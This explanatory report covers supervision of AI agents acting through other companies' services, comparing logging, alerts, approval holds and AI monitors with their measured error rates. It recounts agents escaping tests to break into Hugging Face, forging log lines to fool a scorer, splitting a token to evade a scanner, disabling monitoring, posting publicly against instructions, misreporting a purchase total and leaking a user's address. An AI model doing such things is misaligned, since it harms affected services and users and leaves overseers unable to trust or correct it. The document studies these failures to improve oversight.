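# Supervising what AI agents do through other companies' services and accounts

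## What does it mean to supervise an agent that acts through someone else's service?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Asked about cheap flights, a chatbot answers with text, while an agent may open the airline's site, log in and pay. Much of what an agent does therefore happens on systems its maker does not own, such as a shop's checkout or a bank's payment page. When something goes wrong there, the company that built the agent may never see the result, and the company running the service may not realise that software caused it. Some people who write rules for agents think the companies behind the agents should watch these actions and be able to stop them, while others think a good record, open to inspection afterwards, is enough.

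Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, treat the difference between agents and other software as a matter of degree: a system is more of an agent if it pursues more complex goals in less predictable settings, makes its own plans, and acts directly instead of only advising. A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs "scaffolding", ordinary software that sends it instructions, turns its output into commands that other systems accept, and feeds back the results so that it can choose the next step. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write the full system as S = (M, H, E, U): the model, the harness (their name for the scaffolding), the environment, and the user or institution that delegates authority. The notation is useful because a failure can start in any of the four. For example,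 a capable model can do harm if the harness gives it permissions that the user never meant to grant.

An agent's basic unit of action is the tool call, a structured request that makes other software do something. A call to a shop might name the operation "place order" and supply an item number, a size and an address. Zhu and Cai point out that such calls are easy to inspect, since the service can check who is calling, reject a malformed request, and keep a copy. But a well-formed call can still go against the user's wishes, and a series of individually permitted calls can produce a result that nobody would have permitted.

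Many services offer no such interface, so an agent has to use the screen as a person would. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes an agent, released in early 2025, that reads screenshots and uses a mouse and keyboard. An agent that works this way can use far more services, but its supervisors have much less information about its actions, because a click means little to anyone who cannot see what was under the cursor.

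### Getting into the account

An agent acting for someone can get into that person's account in two ways. The first is delegated access, which is permission granted through the service itself, limited in scope and revocable. It usually works through OAuth, a standard that *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) illustrates with a woman who wants a printing company to print photos she keeps on another site. She logs in with a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request, without revealing her password to the printing company. The server then issues the company an access token, a string of characters that represents a specific set of permissions and a lifetime. The photo site checks the token whenever the company requests a photo.

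In credential sharing, the cruder method, the account holder gives the agent her own username and password. According to Hardt, the outside company then has to store the password, gets much broader access than the job requires, and exposes everything the password protects if it is broken into. The account holder also cannot shut out one company without changing the password, which shuts out all of them. Credential sharing also makes supervision harder, because the agent looks to the service like its own customer. In the early agent purchases that TechRadar's *I'm a payments expert* describes, the shop received card details as if a person had typed them and probably did not know that an agent was buying. Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026) summarises reports from October 2026 about agents in American bank accounts, which likewise involved many customers' own logins.

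Some products fall between the two. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler recounts that Operator asked him to take over its browser and type his passwords himself, and kept no record while he did. That protected the passwords but didn't limit the session that followed, in which Operator could use everything Fowler could, including the credit cards he had saved with grocery delivery services.

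Four parties are involved when an agent acts through someone else's service. The developer trains the model and often runs an agent product built on it. The deployer uses an agent in its own business or offers it to customers. The account holder is the person or firm whose account the agent uses, and the third-party service is the shop, bank or mail provider on which the agent acts. One company can fill several of these roles, and a purchase usually involves at least two third-party services, the shop and whoever handles the payment.

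### A shirt that the customer did not order

Luitel (2026) gives a simple example in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*. A customer tells an agent to find her a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and buys it. Suppose that some weeks earlier she had connected the agent to her account at the shop, with permission that included checkout. She disputes the charge, and everyone involved checks their records.

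| Party | What its records show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Developer or deployer running the agent | The instruction not to buy, and the agent's calls to the shop | Which charge on which card those calls produced |
| Shop | An order through the customer's account, made with a valid token | What she told the agent that day |
| Payment service | A charge from the shop | Whether a person or an agent placed the order, and on what instruction |
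| Account holder | Her request, the order confirmation, the card statement | What the agent did in between, and why |

All of these records may be accurate and still not settle whether she authorised the purchase. The shop would conclude that she did because the token was valid, while the agent company would conclude that she did not because she had explicitly ruled it out. The token gives standing permission to buy from the shop, but her instruction limited that permission for one task and never left the agent company's systems.

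The agent company's log comes closest to settling the matter, since it holds both the instruction and the checkout call. But that company may have money at stake in the answer, and neither the shop nor the bank can tell whether the log is complete and unaltered. The log is also hard to match to the charge. As Luitel notes, the shop may recognise the agent company without being able to identify the particular agent, and the payment service may label the same customer differently. The log also doesn't rule out that the customer changed her mind and ordered the shirt herself. Payment protocols designed for agents have begun to carry signed evidence of the customer's limits from one company to the next.

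Public standards do not yet cover her case. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the American standards agency NIST, ask how agents could keep tamper-proof logs and how to tie each action to a human authorisation. But the first project they propose covers agents inside organisations and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

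Something very like the shirt case has happened. Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and walked away from his computer. Operator bought a dozen for $13.19, plus $18.24 in tip, delivery and other fees, for a total of $31.43. Fowler had not asked for a purchase, but he had not forbidden one either, so his case is a little weaker than the shirt customer's. He learned of the purchase from his credit card app. Operator also reported it afterward in its own window, but gave the total as $19.68. An agent's summary of what it has done is therefore poor evidence of what it did, and a useful log must come from the calls or screens themselves.

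### From a record to a reversal

Four words do most of the work in arguments about supervision, and people often use them loosely. The shirt helps to keep them apart.

Logging is recording actions so that someone can examine them later. It would have preserved the instruction and the order, but the shirt would still have arrived. Monitoring is examining actions, by software or by people, as they happen or soon after. A program that compared the checkout call with the words "do not buy" could have raised a flag within seconds, perhaps early enough to cancel the order if the flag reached someone who could do so. Active supervision is monitoring with the authority and the means to hold, stop or reverse an action. It would have held the checkout call while the customer answered a question, and no order would have reached the shop.

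Disclosure means telling users, the public, regulators or affected services about an agent's properties, actions or failures. Before the purchase, a warning that the agent sometimes buys without asking might have led the customer to leave checkout out of its permissions. After the purchase, a notice could have told her and the shop that the agent had gone against its instructions. Either disclosure could be valuable, but neither would by itself have stopped that order.

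Between a bare record and an undone purchase lie several steps, and a company can take the early ones without the later ones.

1. Record: the system stores the instruction, the call, the time and the result.
2. Review: a person or a program reads the record and compares it with what the account holder asked for. This may take place the same second or after a complaint three weeks later.
3. Alert: someone who can respond hears about the action. Fowler's card app did this for the eggs, without knowing that an agent was involved.
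4. Hold for approval: the action waits until a person agrees to it. According to AARP, ChatGPT's agent mode asks for permission before it makes a purchase or sends an email.
5. Stop: someone halts the agent partway through, or withdraws its access. *Computer Use Gains Momentum* describes a separate model that watched Operator in real time and paused it when its behaviour looked suspicious.
6. Reversal: the shop cancels the order, the bank returns the money, or the account holder restores the file.

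The hold would have served the shirt customer best, but the egg purchase shows how it can fail. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase, yet it bought the eggs without asking. The company told Fowler that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". If the agent has to request the hold, the hold is only as reliable as the agent. Holds also take up the user's time. Zhu and Cai observe that delegation loses its value if people must confirm every action, and that people who see too many prompts may approve them without reading.

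When supervision fails, a customer may still be able to reverse an agent's purchase, but that depends on whether she authorised it, which the records left open. American cardholders can dispute charges they did not authorise. However, KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that, according to several large banks, a customer who authorised an agent to buy may have to bear the cost when it misinterprets her instructions. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* reported that American Express has promised to protect eligible customers from charges that result from an agent's error, and Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* describes it as the only card provider to offer this. Some actions cannot be reversed at all, such as giving a customer's home address to a stranger.

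A draft U.S. Senate bill would expressly require some of these steps but not others. Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, covers agents that act for users on large online platforms. These agents would have to keep real-time records, show them to the user on request, and not act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. Users would get an easy way to revoke an agent's access. The draft's list of duties for agents does not include alerts or holds. The company offering the agent would have to take "reasonable measures" to secure compliance, and regulators would have to decide whether those measures include either one.

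### Inside the scope, outside it, and off the premises

In the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Georgia Tech security researcher Veronica Rivera, interviewed by the Associated Press, likens using an agent to handing someone your keys and a to-do list. The keys represent access, and the list represents scope, the actions the account holder has authorised the agent to take. The comparison separates three quite different situations that people regularly treat as one when they discuss "rogue" agents.

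An agent can have authorised access, take only permitted actions and still cause harm. If a customer says "buy me a shirt for less than $30" and the agent buys a $28 shirt in an ugly green, it has acted within its scope. Fowler's Operator, while looking for a cheaper internet plan, missed a minus sign and mistook a discount of $13 a month for a price of $13 a month. A supervisor who checks only for permission would miss that error, because the agent did nothing unauthorised.

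An agent may also have valid access but go beyond its scope, as with the shirt. The keyboard sale in the AP story is a less clear example. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, sent a message from Robb's account saying that he was there. Robb knew nothing of it. He had granted "always allow" permissions but assumed the agent would still check with him before accepting offers or giving out his address. Muse arguably stayed within its scope if the permission setting defines it, but clearly exceeded it if Robb's reasonable expectations do. The case is clearer for another of his items, where Muse apparently signalled that he would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, and Meta acknowledged the error.

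Meta built the agent and owns the marketplace, so a gap between companies cannot explain what happened to Robb. He still had no access to the evidence he needed. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* notes that his screenshots do not show why Muse treated the pickup as approved, and that only a log or an explanation from Meta would.

An agent's scope is often unclear because the account holder never specified its limits. CBS News retells the case of a startup founder who told an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent got him one for a fee of $30,000, which he could not afford. He had presumably thought it unnecessary to say that he wouldn't spend that much. A monitor that compares actions with the literal instruction would have found nothing wrong, which is a reason to hold large payments for approval regardless of the instruction.

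Finally, an agent may have no permission to be on the service at all. This can happen when a developer is running the agent in its own tests, with no customer or criminal involved. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* reported that in July 2026 an agent broke out of OpenAI's testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In such a case there is no account holder to ask for approval and no token to revoke. The service can defend itself once it notices the intruder, but only the developer can stop the agent before it arrives.

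## What have activity logs caught, and what have they missed?

The Hugging Face break-in is an unusually good test of logging, because OpenAI was better placed to read its agents' records than most companies will be when a customer's agent misbehaves. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, even though the agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, on tasks OpenAI had set. OpenAI also kept transcripts of the agents' tool calls and chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts), and it needed nobody's permission to read them or to switch the agents off.

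OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws in software. It had turned off safeguards that its products carry, to find out the most the models could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but it gave them access to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, which they turned into a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board between 8 and 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI.) According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*,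 Hugging Face's own investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and estimated that the activity inside their systems lasted roughly two and a half days.

### Sixty-nine days

Agents were using the message board long before the July break-in. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent in a training run could not find a file and left a note asking other agents to upload it. On 26 May, agents reached the internet through Artifactory. The same day, other agents wrote files to Hugging Face's platform using strangers' access tokens, which they had found in public view. OpenAI has found no link between those files and the break-in, but its records for 26 May already showed agents acting on another company's service through other people's accounts.

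Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and instances of prohibited internet access. OpenAI does not say in its published accounts what the team did next.

On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The responders had the essential facts two weeks before the break-in, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

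A week later the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down, and on 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident. This time the responders discovered that someone or something had gained administrator access. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it and told the software's maker about the flaw. Tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, and they had a new board by that afternoon.

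| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew of it | Days before OpenAI made the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message | Apparently nobody | 69 |
| Late May | Agents use the board and reach the internet | One internal team | About 55 |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about scanning | On-call responders, who let the run go on | 23 |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident | Incident responders and their leaders | 15 |
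| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face, within days | 9 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | Everyone, including OpenAI | 4 |
| 19 July | A security tool raises an alert about credentials | OpenAI's security staff | 1 |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | Both companies | 0 |

For the first two weeks, the problem was that nobody seems to have been reading. From late May onwards, the problem was that what people at OpenAI knew did not reach anyone who both understood its importance and could act on it, although they had seen the board at least twice before 5 July. OpenAI concedes that the leaders who handled the July incident were not aware of the board's existence or its significance. Those leaders therefore treated the matter as a software flaw, fixed it, and let the tests restart. The internal team had seen the board more than six weeks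 before the break-in, and halting these runs during that time might well have prevented it.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI claims that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. No such system was running on these tests. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after the event, and after using hindsight to make its monitors better at recognising this behaviour. Staff might also not have acted on such an alert, since the alert of 27 June reached a person two weeks before the breach and that person let the run continue.

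OpenAI now requires the people who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses what went wrong in June.

Even when everyone agrees that something is wrong, a slow response lets agents continue. On 19 July the decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC, but staff didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 passwords, keys and similar secrets from one of OpenAI's own stores. California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges a shorter delay on 20 September, IBTimes UK reported. According to the state, the company detected within minutes that an agent had escaped from a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

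The account of who knew what inside OpenAI comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues agreed with the company to leave its safeguards and its own investigation out of their inquiry, and nearly all the data they examined dates from 7 July or later, after the missed warnings. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape while assuring the public of constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegation. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

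### The company that noticed

Hugging Face caught the intruders without help from OpenAI. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relayed the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not whose. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement when it went public on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

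The alert of 19 July at first seemed unrelated. But the next day OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

The Hugging Face break-in followed the same pattern as the shirt purchase. Hugging Face's logs showed the break-in but not who was responsible, while nobody had connected the agents' activity in OpenAI's logs to a break-in. Unlike in the shirt case, OpenAI could have made the connection alone. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack on Hugging Face. Searching the board for the victim's name on 17 July would very probably have identified the culprits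 three days sooner. Nobody did so, presumably because nobody had a reason to suspect OpenAI's own agents.

Hugging Face, the victim, also needed time to establish what its logs showed. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* compares the company's first notice, which reported access to limited internal datasets and credentials, with the reconstruction it published eleven days later, on 27 July. The reconstruction added a detailed timeline and reported that the intruders had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with security tests. Dubach cautions that investigators cannot conclude that no data was taken just because they see no bulk copying in the logs they reviewed.

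### What investigators need

Once people read the records, they could date many steps to the minute and establish that about 95% of the agents ran on an experimental research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells. Explaining the attack requires more than a list of actions, but they could begin to do that too.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows its approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a pilot's mistake back to the conditions and management behind it. The paper sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors are choices in training and design, contextual factors are features of the task, tools and information the agent encounters, and cognitive errors are failures in how the agent perceives, understands, decides or acts. To find these causes, investigators need activity logs,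 documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used.

All three kinds of record were needed to explain the Hugging Face case. Someone who read only the actions would see agents persistently attacking things. The test explains much of that persistence, because it often gave the agents impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Training records show a system factor, since OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded the model for cheating and for probing its surroundings, and both grew more common as training went on. The chains of thought show a cognitive error. One agent noted that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. When another agent posted "GO" on the board, the first treated that as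 authorisation and carried on.

The chains of thought also led to a different explanation of the agents' motive. Hugging Face's investigators, working from the traces on their own side, believed that the agents were after models, datasets and reference solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents already had the answer they were supposed to submit, but expected the scorer to reject it because they had obtained it in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained. A company that acted on Hugging Face's explanation would hide its answer keys better, which would have done little to stop agents that mainly wanted information about the scorer.

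Chains of thought and browser histories are also among the most sensitive records a company holds, especially when the agent has been working in someone's mailbox or bank account. Ezell and colleagues observe that existing AI incident databases, which depend on voluntary and mostly public information, usually lack these records. They propose that developers and deployers keep them and give them to investigators on request. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in more depth, ideally by independent researchers.

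### Too much to read, and not all of it true

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and some 1.2 million entries from the message board. The three investigators could not read all this in their six days at OpenAI, so they used roughly $400,000 in computing credits to have AI agents read it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators acknowledge that their AI readers made errors that went unnoticed for some time, tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and could conceivably have lied. A company that keeps complete logs of its agents has the same difficulty every day, usually with less money to spend on it.

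The logs were also incomplete. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not feasibly supply them, so the investigators reconstructed approximate times. Most transcripts were missing some small piece. The investigators believe they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board for the period they studied, but only by their third visit. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. The later, much larger set led them to revise their report considerably. Whoever selects the records for an outside investigator therefore has a good deal of influence over the findings, even when acting in good faith.

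Agents also falsified some of the records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain a false command or result. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". The agents were looking for ways to deceive the automated scorer, not human readers. Every forgery the investigators found was a small, obvious experiment. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but could not rule them out.

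OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool calls affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the forged lines in the transcripts it handed over, unless its monitors read from another source. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) gives a further reason for doubt. California's attorney general cites an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An agent that can write to its own log could falsify it, so the tamper-proof logs that the NIST draft asks about would have to be stored where the agent cannot access them.

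### From test runs to customers' agents

The Hugging Face attack and the episode of 20 September both began in OpenAI's own tests or training, with no customer involved. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models also accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. This is one of several incidents the state cites, along with OpenAI's admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The reported allegation gives a date for the access but not for its discovery, so we can't tell from it how long the evidence went unread.

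These cases don't show that an agent hired to buy groceries is likely to attack the shop's systems, because the test conditions were very different from ordinary use. The model behind most of the Hugging Face activity was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and some of the agents could reason at far greater length than its products allow. OpenAI also reports that the tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions of its ordinary ChatGPT product. That result comes from the company's own preliminary experiments. One of the models in these cases, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also a commercial model, though it ran with reduced safeguards.

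The failures to read logs and escalate problems apply much more readily to agents used outside OpenAI. They had little to do with how dangerous the agents were, and the conditions that made logging difficult at OpenAI are worse elsewhere. A customer's agent leaves scattered records, as the shirt purchase did, and a household has no on-call security staff.

An agent can also do damage before anyone opens the log. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2024 post by Buck Shlegeris about an agent that had remote access to a user's computer and made unintended changes that left the machine unusable. A log of its commands could later show the owner which change was responsible, provided a copy was kept elsewhere. The agents at Hugging Face, by contrast, needed days, and someone reading the log attentively could have interrupted them at many points.

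## How can an agent's actions be supervised while they happen, and how well does it work?

To interrupt an agent, a supervisor has to judge its actions before they run, or soon enough afterwards to stop the next ones. Companies do this in four ways, usually in combination. They write fixed rules about what the agent may do, have a second AI model judge each action, have a model judge the whole sequence of actions so far, or ask a person to judge them.

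Nearly all the measurements come from coding agents, which write and run software for programmers, and many come from the companies that sell them. Programmers can undo most of an agent's mistakes because they keep earlier versions of their files, but nobody can undo giving a person's home address to a stranger. A miss rate that is acceptable in coding may therefore be too high for an agent that handles someone's mail or money.

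### Fixed permission rules

A permission rule allows or forbids a type of action, or makes the agent stop and ask. Ordinary software checks each tool call against the rules before passing it on. The check adds almost no delay and gives the same result every time, however persuasive the agent's reasons sound. If a rule had forbidden the checkout call, the shirt customer's agent could still have searched but could not have bought anything.

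The software checks only the form of the call, such as the name of the operation, a file path or a web address, but many of the limits people care about depend on something else. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines security rules that programmers wrote in plain English for Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. An automated classifier judged that Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them. That figure was too high, since human labels on a sample confirmed only about a third of the classifier's matches. "Never commit secrets", for example, depends on what a file contains, which permission patterns do not inspect. Other rules depend on what the user meant, as "don't buy it yet" would.

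Strict rules also interfere with useful work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests software that predicts which permissions a task needs and withholds the rest. One classifier withheld at least one needed permission in 21% of tasks. Another, which used Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku, did so in 11% of tasks but left agents with more of the risky access they did not need.

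Users often respond to tight rules by writing looser ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some system commands without asking. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, so it can write a program that does what the other rules forbid.

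### A second model as judge

A second model can supervise an agent by considering what its actions mean. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can act freely. When it needs to reach outside, such as to connect to a website, the software can pause the action and ask a separate reviewing agent for approval instead of the user. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the reviewer receives the planned action and some recent context. The reviewer approves or denies the request and gives a reason. After a denial, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the main agent must find a materially safer way to proceed or ask the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents this as an alternative to both constant interruptions and no oversight.

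Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar system in more detail, with error rates. It works like this:

1. Software immediately allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project's own folder, which the programmer can review and undo.
2. A model checks almost everything else before it runs. It answers with a bare yes or no, and Anthropic instructs it to block when in doubt.
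3. If the quick check blocks an action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.
4. If the block stands, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system hands the decision to a person.

The judge sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that it can't persuade the judge to make a bad decision. It also removes the tools' output, because a hostile web page can contain instructions meant to hijack an AI model. As a result, the judge can't always tell where a detail came from. If this design had been used for shopping, the judge would have seen both "don't buy it" and the checkout call, which is all the information it needed in the shirt case. But it would not have seen the tip and fees that more than doubled the cost of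 Fowler's eggs if those appeared only on the shop's pages.

Anthropic doesn't say how many seconds the check takes. Most actions need only a quick check that gives a one-word answer, and the slower reasoning runs only on actions the quick check has blocked. Even a wait of several seconds would hardly matter to someone ordering groceries.

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the slower check cut that to 0.4%. But the slower check also let through some dangerous actions that the quick check had stopped, which raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. These miss rates are based on only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, so the true miss rate of the whole system could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

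In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had permitted the action. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), and the judge treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. More computing power may not solve this, because the difficulty is in working out what the user meant. The same problem would arise with Robb's "always allow" setting, which he did not think covered his home address.

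Anthropic reports better results from later tests in its August article, where auto mode blocked 89% of 1,053 planted dangerous commands. The testing company Apollo Research also devised attacks on auto mode, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the judge. But both sets of tests used only invented dangers, which are often more blatant than those an overeager agent creates. Although there are only 52 real cases, they are probably the better guide to an agent that is trying to help and goes too far.

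Another test in the article provides little evidence about how well the judge works. Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic commissioned, planted hostile instructions in material the agents would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's recent models in auto mode. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average when the same models ran with no permission checks, so nearly all of the protection came from the models themselves.

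*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), by two researchers at the bank Barclays, uses a model's internal activity just before a tool call to predict whether the model needs a tool and how risky its next call will be. The first prediction was more reliable than the second. The risk labels came from groups of keywords that sort actions by type, so sending a message counts as riskier than looking something up. The method can flag actions that deserve a closer look, but it can't establish whether the user wanted them. It also requires access to the inside of the model.

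### Watching the whole sequence

A judge that reviews actions one at a time can miss their combined effect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) gives two examples from the company's internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. This model often kept trying when it met a barrier in its sandbox, whereas earlier models stopped and returned to the user.

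In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's rules called for entries on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its entry on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it and used the idea.

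The other case shows more clearly why checking single actions fails. The model tried to recover solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and a scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token. The model then split the token into pieces that the scanner did not detect and reassembled it later. Programs routinely split and join text, so a reviewer who saw only those steps would have had little reason to object. Seeing the earlier block as well would have made it obvious that the model was evading the scanner.

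The model had said, in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner. Anthropic's judge would not have seen either statement, because Anthropic removes the agent's commentary. A supervisor that reads the commentary can catch an agent that admits what it is doing, but a persuasive excuse may also mislead it. Anthropic regards showing the supervisor the commentary and removing it as complementary approaches, and a company has good reason to use both if it can afford to.

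OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a user's limits or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the work and decides whether it should continue. The model had also been bad at retaining its instructions over long sessions, so OpenAI trained it to do this better before restoring limited access.

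To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that those they missed were all of low severity. It gives no numbers for misses or false alarms, though it says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. The severity ratings also deserve some scepticism. One of the misses rated low severity was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

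Trajectory monitoring is slower than checking each action because a pattern takes several steps to appear, and some damage may be done by then. Each review also takes more computing power as the record gets longer. And a sequence can look harmless until its last step, as when an agent searches for shirts and then checks out.

None of this helps where the monitor isn't running. OpenAI published its account on the same day it learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in happened during tests that its system for monitoring chains of thought did not cover. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened the internal monitoring meant to detect their misbehaviour, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

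### How many alerts are real?

A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones sounds accurate. In practice, nearly all of its alerts may be false, because harmless actions are so much more common. If *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *r* the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, and *f* its false-positive rate, then

share of alerts that are real = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

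The top of the fraction counts the harmful actions that the monitor flags, and the bottom counts everything it flags. Suppose a company's agents perform one million actions a day, and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, for a total of 100. The monitor catches 90 of these and also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless actions, or 9,999. The company's reviewers receive 10,089 alerts, of which 0.9% are for harmful actions. At three minutes per alert, reviewing them takes about 504 hours a day, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts.

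Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1%, while still catching the same number of harmful actions, reduces the number of alerts to about 1,090. Of these, 8.3% are correct. Reviewing them all takes about 54 hours, or a day's work for seven people.

The table adds the error rates that Anthropic measured for its own system, applied to the same hypothetical company.

| Monitor | Harmful actions caught, of 100 | False alarms | Alerts that are real | Reviewer hours a day |
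|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, flags 1% of harmless actions | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 504 |
| Catches 90%, flags 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% | 54 |
| Anthropic's quick check alone (93.4%, 8.5%) | 93 | 84,992 | 0.1% | 4,254 |
| Anthropic's quick and slow checks together (83%, 0.4%) | 83 | 4,000 | 2.0% | 204 |

On these figures, the slower check saves more than 4,000 hours of reading a day and lets through about ten more harmful actions. Few companies would reject that tradeoff, but people harmed by the additional actions might.

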